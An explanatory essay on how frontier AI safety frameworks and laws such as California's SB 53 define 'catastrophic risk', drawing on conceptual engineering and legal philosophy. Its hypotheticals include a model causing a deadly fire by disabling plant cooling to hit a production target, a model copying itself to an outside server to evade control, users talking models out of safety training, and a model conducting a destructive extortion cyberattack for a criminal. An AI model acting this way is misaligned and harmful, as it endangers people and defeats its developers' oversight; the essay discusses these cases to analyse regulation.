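# How Frontier AI Safety Policies Define Catastrophe

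## What the definitions are and what depends on them

In a frontier AI safety policy, an AI developer sets out which severe risks it tracks in its most capable models, how it tests for them, and what it will do when they appear. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These policies usually rely on a definition of a very bad outcome, under a label such as "catastrophic risk" or "severe harm", and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since written their own definitions. The wording of a definition affects which models a company has to test, which incidents it has to report to a government, and when it must add safeguards or hold a model back.

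### From voluntary policy to legal duty

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. According to METR's survey of these policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies agreed to publish one at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all. The commitments left open what the thresholds should measure. According to the passage quoted in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a company could define them by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting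 in which it deploys a model.

California made the practice a legal requirement on its second attempt. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. A year later he signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, describes it as the first state law to require standardized safety disclosures from frontier developers. In a passage reproduced in the compliance dataset *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), the legislature explained that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

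SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework, which must include the developer's own thresholds for recognising a model that could pose a catastrophic risk. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, explain that this makes the developer's commitments legally binding, with a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. The state therefore defines the catastrophe, while the company chooses the warning signs and tests it will be held to. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend this arrangement by arguing that companies have much of the relevant expertise and government bodies can check their claims. However, it gives developers a motive to make vague commitments, because these are harder to break.

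Other governments have passed similar laws. New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026 to follow California's law closely, and the amended act applies from 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted its own version in July 2026, which the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor describes as the first US state AI law to make developers retain independent auditors. In the European Union, the AI Act places safety duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice explains how to meet them. Companies that sign the Code must sort each "systemic risk" into measurable tiers, define those tiers by what a model can do, and include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. According to Kodama and Chen, compliance is expected from August 2025 and enforcement starts in August 2026.

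Each company currently writes its own thresholds, but California may soon leave companies less room to do so. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations that the state set baseline standards and gain the power to order a shutdown in an emergency (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

### What the company policies share

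METR's survey covers twelve companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. It breaks their policies into nine elements and counts how many policies contain each one. METR has published several editions of the survey, and the counts grew modestly between the March 2025 and December 2025 editions, which cover the same twelve companies.

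| Element of the policy | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Security for model weights (the files that make up a trained model) | 11 | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing | 7 | 7 |
| Stated timing or frequency of tests | 9 | 9 |
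| Oversight of the company's compliance | 10 | 12 |
| Procedure for updating the policy | 12 | 12 |

The three policies without capability thresholds belong to Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Cohere's differs from most of the others in that, as METR notes, it does not focus solely on catastrophe. Its listed risks include malware, insecure code and illegally discriminatory outputs. Among the rest, three dangers recur most often: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to supervise it.

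These counts record only whether a policy includes an element, so a vague mention counts as much as a precise one. G42's policy is counted in the first row because it states that the company will watch for capabilities that "could facilitate cybersecurity threats", a phrase that arguably fits any model able to write code. Magic's policy is counted in the same row for a much more exact condition, that the model cuts a malicious expert's cost of finding new software vulnerabilities, or of breaking critical infrastructure, to a tenth or less.

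The survey is also a year old. METR's list of updates shows no newer edition as of late November 2026, and some of the policies have changed since the survey. Anthropic, for example, replaced the version METR read with a third version in February 2026. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) still relied on the December counts in July, so those counts remain the best overview available, but any single company's entry is worth checking against its current policy.

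### Harm, capability and risk

Companies, lawmakers and commentators use the word "threshold" for at least three different things.

A *harm threshold* is the amount of death, injury or loss at which an outcome counts as catastrophic. California sets its threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A harm threshold describes an event, so a person could apply it to a flood as easily as to an AI model.

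A *capability threshold* describes what a model can do, and a model that meets it needs stronger safeguards even if nobody has used the model, or tried to use it, to cause harm. A model meets the weapons threshold in Amazon's policy if it gives a non-expert enough extra help, beyond public research and existing tools, to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This extra help is usually called "uplift".

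A *risk threshold* limits the likelihood of a given amount of harm. Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Their example for AI, which leaves the numbers blank, is that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that company frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, do not usually contain explicit quantitative risk thresholds.

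In principle the three fit together. Koessler and colleagues describe a procedure in which a company first decides the highest likelihood of a given harm it will accept, then maps the ways a model could cause that harm, and finally sets the capability threshold at the level where the harm would become too likely. In practice, they found in 2024, companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm and gave little attention to how likely this was. Whether companies should give likelihood more weight is disputed, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

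The policies' vocabulary obscures the difference between a model's capabilities and the probability of harm. Koessler and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called levels of capability "risk thresholds". Meta's policy defines its "high" and "moderate" risk thresholds by the amount of uplift a model provides. A company can therefore report that a model falls below its risk threshold without having estimated a probability.

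### How a definition becomes a duty

Suppose a developer worries that someone will use its model to seize the controls of a town's water plant. It first defines the harm as a single incident that kills more than 50 people. It then describes a capability that could lead to that harm, which is guiding a person with no hacking experience through a break-in to a typical plant's control system. The developer cannot test this on a real plant, so it builds a simulated one, recruits volunteers with no hacking experience, and gives them 20 attempts with the model's help. Under its policy, five successes count as crossing the threshold.

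The volunteers succeed seven times, so the developer must add safeguards before release, such as filters that block requests of this kind. If outside testers bypass the filters, the developer must halt the release until it has better ones.

Reporting takes a shorter route. If the developer releases the model and an attack on a real plant follows, someone has to compare the event with the harm threshold directly, and the simulated plant no longer matters. Under a law that asked only about that threshold, an attack that killed 60 people would require a report and an attack that killed 40 would not. (California's actual list of reportable incidents is longer, and some entries on it have no minimum number of victims.)

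Changing one part of the wording can change the result for the same model. If the definition requires 1,000 deaths, an attack on a small town's water plant no longer counts. The developer has to ask about attacks on many plants at once, which are harder. The volunteers who succeeded seven times against one plant may fail every time, in which case the policy requires no safeguards. If the harm stays at 50 deaths but the model must break in without human help, successes in which the volunteers had to supply a step of their own no longer count. If that happened in four of the seven, only three remain, which is below the threshold for safeguards.

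The result also depends on how the test is designed. Adding a working alarm to the simulation might cut the successes to two, and giving each volunteer an extra week might raise them to twelve. A weak test makes a capable model look safe, so METR checks whether companies commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities. Only seven of the twelve companies do. Even when the harm, the capability and the test are the same, the required response can vary. After the same seven successes, one company might have promised to "apply appropriate safeguards" and another not to release the model, which are very different duties.

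Real policies differ on each of these points. xAI ties deployment directly to a test score, requiring that the model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. That score measures how often the model complies, not how much it knows. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches its "High" level, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical", whether or not the company plans to release it.

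Anterola and colleagues found that companies describe dangerous cyber capabilities differently. OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model's help would add expected harm "at severe scale", so the same model can cross OpenAI's "High" threshold but not Google DeepMind's. They add that companies often rely on private internal tests, which makes it difficult for outsiders to verify that a model has crossed any threshold.

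The harm thresholds that start these chains also vary widely. California, New York and Illinois all use more than 50 people harmed or more than $1 billion in damage. According to CSIS, a Michigan bill keeps an earlier figure of 100 deaths. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

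## How conceptual engineering assesses a definition

Nobody can find out whether a catastrophe begins at 50 victims or at thousands by studying catastrophes, so a critic of any harm threshold needs another standard. Philosophers who work on *conceptual engineering* have debated for decades what that standard could be. They ask whether a concept is any good and whether people would do better with a different one, whereas philosophers usually try to describe a concept, by working out what "knowledge" or "cause" means and which cases fall under it. Most work in conceptual engineering concerns concepts such as truth, race and gender, but philosophers have recently applied it to the term "AI safety" too.

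### Carnap's explication and Strawson's objection

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out the best-known version of conceptual engineering in 1950. He called it *explication*, which means replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one that can be used in its place. One of his examples was "fish". The everyday word once covered whales as well as herring, which caused no trouble at the fish market but made it harder for zoologists to make general statements about kinds of animal. Zoologists replaced it with a concept that Carnap labelled *piscis*, roughly a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water. The new concept excluded whales, but fishmongers could keep using the everyday word as before.

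*Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun 2015) divides explication into two steps. The philosopher or scientist first clarifies the old concept informally, by separating its senses (an animal and the zodiac sign of the same name, for example) and listing clear cases. The second step is to give explicit rules for the new concept in the terms of the theory that will use it. Carnap judged the new concept by its similarity to the old one, its exactness, its simplicity and its fruitfulness, meaning how many general laws it can be used to state. He used simplicity only to choose between candidates that did about equally well on the other criteria. All four criteria are matters of degree, so a concept can have several adequate replacements and no uniquely correct one.

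Brun argues, against Carnap's own wording, that a good replacement for a concept need not be more exact than the original, as long as it is no vaguer. *Piscis* may be just as vague as "fish", but it is a better concept for zoologists because they can state more general truths about the animals it groups together. Similarly, California's threshold of "more than 50 people" makes a rule easier to apply, but whether it makes a better concept depends on whether events above the threshold call for a different response from those below it.

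In 2006 the International Astronomical Union carried out an explication when it voted to adopt a definition of "planet". According to the article *Explication* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, astronomers had kept finding objects that resembled the nine known planets, but had no binding definition for classifying them. Under the new definition, a planet orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto, until then a clear case of a planet, no longer qualified, while the other eight kept their status.

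The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that this method cannot solve the problems philosophers typically have. Those problems arise from everyday concepts, and to answer them by laying down rules for a scientific substitute is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". It is also hard to show that the new concept is worth having. Its inventor must explain how it relates to the old one, which takes a firm grasp of the old one, and anyone with that grasp may not need the replacement.

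Brun replies that the charge of changing the subject has to be judged against a purpose, and that anyone proposing a new concept should specify which departures from the old usage are acceptable. For example, botanists count bananas and aubergines as berries, but not strawberries or blackberries. A cook who asked for berries and got an aubergine could fairly complain that the botanist had changed the subject, but the definition causes no problem in botany. Brun accepts Strawson's objection in cases where the old concept is itself what people want to understand.

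Pinder (2017), in *On Strawson's critique of explication as a method in philosophy*, thinks the slogan about changing the subject is unfair to Strawson. On Pinder's reading, Strawson could accept that a replacement concept is relevant to the original problem and still insist that the main task is to explain how.

It seems reasonable to ask a safety policy, too, to explain how its more exact measure bears on the original question. Suppose people want to know whether xAI's model could help someone make a biological weapon. xAI's limit on how often the model may answer restricted queries is much more exact than that question, but until someone explains how the rate relates to the model's ability to help make a weapon, xAI has replaced the question with a different one.

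### Haslanger's ameliorative analysis

Carnap judged concepts by what they do for a theory. The American philosopher Sally Haslanger extended the question to politics, and her account of gender has become the standard example of *ameliorative analysis*, which means asking what a concept is for and which definition would best serve that purpose. (She called the method "analytical" at first and changed the name later.)

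In *Gender and Race*, Haslanger (2000) distinguishes three things a person might want to know when asking "What is gender?" The first is what our ordinary concept of gender contains, which we can find out by reflecting on how we apply it. The second is what the word tracks in the world, which calls for empirical study. The third is why we need such a concept at all, and which concept would best serve that purpose. Haslanger pursues the third. She wants to respect some aspects of ordinary usage, but neither usage nor the empirical facts settle the definition, because part of the task is to decide which phenomenon people ought to be thinking about.

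The next step is to state what the concept is for. Haslanger wants concepts that help feminists and antiracists fight injustice. These concepts must help them identify and explain persistent inequalities between males and females without assuming that all women live alike.

She proposes a definition only after this. Roughly, someone is a woman if her society systematically subordinates her in some respect (economic, political, legal or social) and targets her for this treatment because of bodily features, real or imagined, that people take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction. Someone is a man if his society systematically privileges him because of features taken as evidence of a male's role. The definition mentions no psychological trait or particular social role, so it can group a Chinese woman of the 1790s with an American woman of the 1990s, who may have had very little else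 in common.

Haslanger then considers females whom nobody subordinates, if there are any. She denies that they are counterexamples to her definition, because she wants the concept to pick out people whom sexism disadvantages, and for that purpose these females "are not the ones who matter". They would refute the definition if she were trying to describe how people use "woman", and this is where she departs most sharply from ordinary philosophical analysis. She hopes that one day there will be no more women, in her sense of the word.

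The last step is to choose a label. Haslanger thinks a theorist may redefine an existing word instead of coining a new one if two conditions are met. The word must keep its central functions, such as helping people explain the same core phenomena, and the change must be politically defensible given its aims, effects and setting. She keeps "woman" because she wants readers to see how deeply injustice has shaped their own identities, and she admits that whether this helps will depend on who uses the word and where.

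She also defines "gender" more broadly, without requiring a hierarchy, because people debating what a just society would look like need a way to talk about genders without subordination. So even within one paper, she needed one concept to diagnose an injustice and another to imagine a society without it.

Critics have objected that people do not use "woman" this way, and that the definition makes an unsubordinated woman a contradiction in terms. This is close to Strawson's complaint, and Haslanger can answer it by pointing to her stated purpose. A harder case is a trans woman whom the people around her do not perceive as female. She does not meet the definition, but many feminists would say that their politics should protect her. Haslanger tests an exclusion by asking whether it conflicts with the values behind the inquiry, and if those feminists are right, this one does. A counterexample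 can therefore still count against a definition under her method, but only if the purpose required the definition to cover that case.

The same reasoning applies to harm thresholds. An attack that kills 40 people would seem catastrophic to anyone in the town where it happened, but whether a threshold of 50 deaths is mistaken depends on its purpose. If lawmakers wanted regulators to hear early about such attacks, the threshold is too high, because it excludes this one. If they wanted to identify events so large that a company should stop developing its model, 50 might even be too low.

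Ameliorative analysis offers less help when people disagree about what a definition is for. A developer that wants predictable obligations and a regulator that wants early warning could both follow Haslanger's steps and arrive at different definitions. Haslanger speaks of "legitimate" purposes, but her method does not replace the political argument needed to decide which purposes are legitimate.

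### Arguing about a word by using it

People rarely conduct these arguments openly. The philosopher Peter Ludlow heard a debate on sports radio about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. Both sides knew how fast and strong the horse was and which races it had won, but one speaker used "athlete" to include animals and the other did not.

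Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, agree with Ludlow that the two speakers probably meant different things by the word. This looks like a problem because many philosophers infer that two people who really disagree must mean the same things by their words. Otherwise, each could be right in their own sense, and they would have nothing left to argue about.

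Plunkett and Sundell reject the inference because people can disagree through what they convey as well as through what they literally say. Suppose one person says that a helium nucleus has one proton, and another replies that it has two. On a common theory of number words, "one" literally means at least one, so both sentences are true. The speakers still disagree, because the first conveyed that it has *exactly* one.

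In the radio debate, each speaker says something true in their own sense of "athlete". Each also recommends that sense by using it, and these recommendations conflict. Plunkett and Sundell call such a dispute a *metalinguistic negotiation*.

An argument about how to use a word can be worth having because people act on words. In one example from the literature, two cooks, Oscar and Callie, taste the same chili and argue about whether it is spicy. They agree on how it tastes, but once everyone in the kitchen calls it spicy, nobody will add more chili powder.

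In a more serious example, Plunkett and Sundell imagine two speakers who disagree about whether waterboarding is torture. One uses the United Nations definition, under which torture is the infliction of severe physical or mental suffering to punish someone or to get information. The other uses a former US Justice Department definition, which required pain as severe as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent impairment of a significant body function. The definitions set different harm thresholds, and the treatment of prisoners depends on which one officials adopt.

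Some arguments about a word are factual disputes rather than negotiations. Plunkett and Sundell borrow a case in which a visitor at a party asks what counts as tall in this country, and the host points to the physicist Richard Feynman and says, "Feynman is tall." Another guest could dispute the host's report of the local standard, but they could settle the matter by finding out how people there use the word.

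These cases suggest a two-part test in which both sides get all the relevant facts and each learns how the other uses the word. If they disagreed about what happened, the facts should settle the argument. If they misunderstood each other or disagreed about prevailing usage, learning how people use the word should settle it. If they still disagree, they are probably arguing about how the word *should* be used. The Secretariat debate passes this test because more race footage would not have changed anyone's mind. Landrum calls disputes of this general kind "non-epistemic disagreements" because they look factual but rest on some practical issue.

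### Who controls a meaning

In *Fixing Language* (2018), Herman Cappelen doubts that anyone has the control over language that conceptual engineering seems to need. On the view he favours, a word's meaning depends largely on things outside the speaker's head, including how people introduced the word, how they have used it since, and what they were in contact with when they did. No one knows all of these things in detail or controls them. When Haslanger publishes a definition of "woman", the word may keep its previous meaning. Cappelen does not think philosophers should stop trying to improve concepts, only that they should expect little control over the result.

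Legislatures seem to be an exception, because they can define a term for the purposes of an act and courts will apply that definition. For example, California's legislature defined "fish" to include molluscs, crustaceans, amphibians and invertebrates. In 2022 a state appeals court ruled, in *Almond Alliance of California v. Fish and Game Commission*, that four species of bumblebee could therefore qualify for protection as fish under the state's endangered species law, which does not list insects separately. The ruling did not depend on how English speakers ordinarily use the word, and their usage did not change.

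This answers Cappelen's objection within the statute, and a company can do the same within its own policy. Two problems remain. The first is that the public still uses the ordinary meaning, so a developer could truthfully report that its model poses no "catastrophic risk" in a statutory sense, and many readers would take this as reassurance about catastrophes in general.

The other problem is that a definition relies on other words. California's lawmakers could set the meaning of "fish", but they defined it using "invertebrate", and the almond growers who brought the case argued that "invertebrate" in this context covered only animals that live in water. Lawmakers can define those other words too, but eventually they have to rely on words whose meanings they did not set.

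### Cases that a definition does not settle

Better drafting would help with some of this, but in 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave a reason to think it could never be enough. Suppose chemists found a substance that passed all their precise tests for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. The tests would not settle whether it was gold, because nobody had this possibility in mind when devising them.

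Waismann distinguished the *open texture* of words from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people already hesitate over whether to apply it to ordinary piles of sand, and a rule about the number of grains would fix that. People use "gold" in daily life without this trouble, but the word has open texture because some future case could make them hesitate. More rules cannot remove that possibility, because the new rules may also leave unforeseen cases unsettled.

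The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law, using an example from a 1958 essay. A rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park plainly covers cars, but it is debatable whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart described a core of settled cases surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable ones. Lon Fuller, an American critic, answered with a case meant to unsettle even the core. Local patriots want to put a Second World War army truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is hard to believe that the rule was meant to keep this one out.

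Defining "vehicle" replaces one difficulty with another. If it means a machine with wheels and a motor, the rule keeps out electric wheelchairs and lets in a horse and cart. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are partly undecided. Until a child turns up with an electric toy car, they have not had to weigh that child's pleasure against other people's peace and quiet, so whoever handles the case has to make that choice.

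A numerical harm threshold has open texture as well. Suppose the threshold is more than 50 deaths in a single incident, and someone uses a model to poison the water of ten towns over two months, killing six people in each. The 60 deaths cross the threshold only if the poisonings count as one incident, and the number 50 doesn't settle whether they do.

### What a text means and what it should mean

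People can use almost the same words to argue about what a written definition means and about what it should mean. The lawyers in the bumblebee case argued about what "fish" meant in California's existing law, citing its wording, its history and earlier decisions. An almond grower who lobbied the legislature to remove "invertebrate" from the definition would be arguing about what the law should mean, and the relevant evidence would be the effect on bees and orchards.

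Critics make a mistake if they treat a definition that is too narrow as proof that the company broke its policy, or treat compliance with the policy as proof that the policy is good.

Arguments about what a text means are harder to separate from arguments about what it should mean when a case is unclear. If Hart is right, the text alone does not settle such cases, so a judge deciding what it means must partly decide what it should mean. Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, thought that judges in hard cases are normally still looking for the answer that the law, properly interpreted, already contains.

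The difference between interpreting a text and changing it matters more when the same organisation writes and interprets the text. A court usually cannot amend the statutes it interprets, but a company can amend its own safety policy. When a company announces what an unclear sentence in its policy has always meant, outsiders may struggle to tell whether it has interpreted the policy or changed it.

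There is also a risk of treating too many disputes as negotiations over the meaning of a word. Cappelen objects that people who argue about torture seem to care about torture, and hardly at all about the word "torture". Plunkett and Sundell reply in *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Matters of Language* that they never claimed otherwise, and that speakers in these disputes often care more about other issues than about what a word means, and are right to. Their 2013 paper makes a similar point with a couple who argue about whether Subarus are good cars. The argument is about Subarus, but the couple are having it because they need to decide which car to buy.

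That reply seems right, but it doesn't answer a stronger version of the objection. The Justice Department may have meant the same thing by "torture" as everyone else and been wrong about what counts as torture. In that case the dispute was an ordinary disagreement, and calling it a negotiation presents the department's mistake as a proposal. The two-part test cannot rule this out, because people can persist in an error even when they have all the facts.

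Plunkett and Sundell accept that two speakers might mean the same thing by a word because of something beyond their own habits, such as the wider community's usage. They ask only that critics argue for this independently, and not infer it from the speakers' disagreement. In a later paper, *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, they stress that their case against that inference requires only that a difference in meaning be a plausible explanation. This modest claim does not establish that any particular dispute is a negotiation.

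There is more reason to suspect an ordinary disagreement when a definition is written down than there was with Secretariat. Unlike the radio callers, a developer and its critics usually have an agreed text to consult, and one side may have misread it. It makes sense to check the text and the facts before concluding that they are arguing about how a word should be used.

### Four questions to ask of a definition

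These debates suggest questions to ask about the definitions of catastrophe that lawmakers and companies have written, but they do not supply a formula for the right one.

1. What is the definition for? Lawmakers may want it to trigger a report, a company may want it to tell engineers what to test, and either may use it to decide when work must stop. A wording that suits one of these jobs can be useless for another.

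2. Which cases does it wrongly include or exclude? "Wrongly" has to mean wrongly for that purpose. It is not enough that the result sounds odd, as it does when a bee counts as a fish.

3. Who decides the unclear cases? It could be a court, a regulator, an outside auditor or the company that wrote the definition, and it matters whether anyone can overrule them.

4. Which duty follows? If a company must halt a release when a model meets the definition, a small change of wording can be very expensive. If it only has to "consider" further measures, the same change may cost it nothing.

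## California's "catastrophic risk" and New York's adoption of it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The bill also lists exclusions from the definition.

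Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks, so that lawmakers neither rush into bad policies nor wait too long. The legislature's findings are similar, and stress that public authorities should hear promptly about "ongoing and emerging risks". By that standard, a clause works badly if it keeps officials from learning something they need to know.

### The definition clause by clause

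A risk counts as catastrophic only if it is "foreseeable and material", and the legislature defined neither word. The definition sets no probability threshold, so a developer that puts the chance of a mass poisoning at 1 in 500 a year must decide for itself whether that is material. Developers must report harm that results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", but a risk that nobody could have foreseen does not meet the definition. If a model killed 60 people in a way that no one had imagined, its developer could argue that it had nothing to report under that heading, although officials would learn more from this event than from almost any other. A court might well reject the argument, because the legislature added an instruction to construe the act liberally in line with its purposes.

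The developer's work must also "materially contribute" to the harm. New York's original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered harm "caused or materially enabled" by a developer's use, storage or release of a model. "Materially contribute" seems broader, because a contribution can be material without being indispensable. It is hard to say where ordinary help becomes material. For example, if a gang uses a model to polish emails that trick an employee into giving up a password, the model has contributed, but a fluent writer could have done the same work in an afternoon.

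The harm threshold sets an exact number of people, but SB 53 does not define "serious injury", so it is unclear whether 51 people who spend a night in hospital after breathing chlorine would count. The limits for people and property are also separate, so an attack that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither.

Property can be tangible or intangible, so it includes data and cryptocurrency, but a fall in share value does not count. Lost business is less clear, because if an attack wipes a factory's software and the factory stands idle for a month, the software is lost property but the month's sales may not be. An earlier draft of the bill, from July, might have settled this. It covered damage to "rights in money or property", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

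Each of the three kinds of conduct has its own limits. Help with a weapon must concern its "creation or release", which seems to exclude advice on hiding purchases of materials from the police. The help must also be "expert-level", although a determined amateur might need only the help a good graduate student could give.

The list of crimes omits arson and manslaughter. Suppose a model with legitimate control of a chemical plant switches off a cooling system to meet a production target, causing a fire that kills 60 people. Nobody broke into a computer, and a human manager who did the same would more likely be charged with manslaughter than murder. New York's original act covered any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, so it would probably have included this case.

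A model that copies itself to an outside server clearly evades control. The case is less clear when a user talks a model out of its safety training, because the user evades the developer's control and the model complies.

The exclusion for public information will probably matter most. It covers risks from information that people can find "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The same committee's second *SB 53* (2025) analysis, published in September, traces the bill's approach to a working group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The group had advised lawmakers to focus on *marginal risk*, meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from technologies such as search engines. The committee gives the example that a search engine can point someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a model can combine that information and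 guide the person through making one. A protocol that a model assembles from 200 papers is therefore presumably not excluded, even if every fact in it is public. But if somebody posts the protocol on a website, the exclusion might apply to every later request for it.

The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which would include a lawful military strike planned with a model's help. The remaining exclusion is for harm caused by a model in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

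### One incident or two

Insurers have long fought over the meaning of terms like "single incident". The best-known case concerns the World Trade Center, which the property developer Larry Silverstein leased seven weeks before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and insured for about $3.5 billion per "occurrence". He argued that two planes made two occurrences, which would have doubled the payment.

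Most of the insurers had not yet issued final policies, so the courts had to decide which draft wording bound each one. One standard form treated all losses from a single cause, or from a series of similar causes, as one occurrence. A federal appeals court ruled in 2003 that the attacks were one occurrence under this form. Other insurers had agreed to a form that did not define "occurrence", and in 2004 a jury found that the attacks were two occurrences for nine of them. Nobody disputed how many planes there were or when they struck. Silverstein settled for about $4.6 billion in total.

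California's legislature left "single incident" undefined, much like the second form. The July draft had read "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which is closer to the first. The change affects the case of the poisoner who kills six people in each of ten towns. The July draft would have treated the poisonings as one scheme, but its threshold was more than 100 victims. The 60 victims are enough to meet the enacted law's threshold, but the ten poisonings may not count as a single incident.

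The wording matters even more for financial crime, because a model can repeat a small theft thousands of times. If one model, acting alone, stole $150,000 from each of 10,000 businesses over a year, it would take $1.5 billion in total. Its developer could still describe this as 10,000 incidents, each far below the threshold.

The phrase "arising from a single incident" directly follows the property clause, so someone could argue that it does not limit the clause about deaths. The committee's September analysis applies it to both, and a court would probably agree.

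### A port attack worth $1.4 billion

Suppose a criminal with little technical skill picks a company that runs container ports and decides to extort money from it. She tells a frontier model what she wants, reads its progress report every evening and approves the next step. The model finds an unknown flaw in the company's software, writes code to exploit it and moves through the network to the machines that control the cranes. When the company refuses to pay, she orders the model to destroy everything it can reach. The damage to equipment, data and cargo comes to $1.4 billion, and nobody is hurt.

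The attack meets most of the definition. The risk was foreseeable because the developer had named this kind of attack in its own safety policy, and the model did nearly all the technical work. One company suffered the loss in one night, so it is a single incident on any reading. The loss exceeds $1 billion even without the fall in that company's share price.

This case is difficult because the model committed a cyberattack under human supervision. The supervisor was the criminal, but the definition does not limit "human oversight" to people trying to prevent harm. A state lawyer could argue that the criminal's oversight was not *meaningful*, because she did not understand the code and could not have spotted a mistake in it. However, she chose the target and gave the final order, and it is hard to imagine a more meaningful intervention. The model also did not evade anyone's control, since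 it followed its user's instructions.

On the most natural reading, the attack did not arise from a catastrophic risk. It also does not fit the other categories of critical safety incident, which involve death, bodily injury or a model that deceives its developer, so the developer may report it to the state but does not have to. The law already did not cover one real case, a hacking incident involving OpenAI in July 2026.

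The same loss would have counted if the criminal had given the model a single instruction and left it unsupervised. The text gives no way to tell whether the loss would count in an intermediate case, where a user checks in once a day and approves three of the model's 4,000 actions.

The committee gives two reasons for choosing these kinds of conduct. Each once required expert knowledge, and models that need little or no prompting can commit crimes in ways that earlier technology could not. The first reason applies fully to the port attack, because the criminal could never have carried it out herself. Only the second reason supports excluding the attack from the definition. The legislature did not require a model to act alone when it helps make a weapon, so the definition covers expert help for a poisoner but not for a hacker.

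Few cyberattacks cost more than the law's $1 billion threshold, and officials would surely want to know about any that did. A defender of the clause could say that hackers will soon use models as routinely as other programmers do, so officials would learn little from a report about every attack in which a model played some part. That would be a good argument if the law had no harm threshold.

### What depends on the term

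Most of SB 53's duties concern "catastrophic risk". Some duties apply to every frontier developer, and others only to "large" ones, whose revenue exceeds a set level.

| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year | Large developers |
| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators' part in them, when releasing a new or substantially modified model | Large developers |
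| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk assessments for models in internal use, normally every three months | Large developers |
| Give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for concerns about catastrophic risk | Large developers |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers |
| Report critical safety incidents, two of whose four kinds depend on the term, within 15 days | All frontier developers |
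| Let safety staff disclose dangers from catastrophic risk without retaliation | All frontier developers |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under the act.

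Each large developer sets the capability thresholds in its own framework. A company might promise safeguards for any model that succeeds in at least five of 20 test break-ins. If it then releases a model that succeeded in six and lacks those safeguards, the Attorney General can sue.

The company can also change the threshold to ten. It must then publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve either one. The law therefore requires a company to keep its current promises but allows it to replace them with weaker ones.

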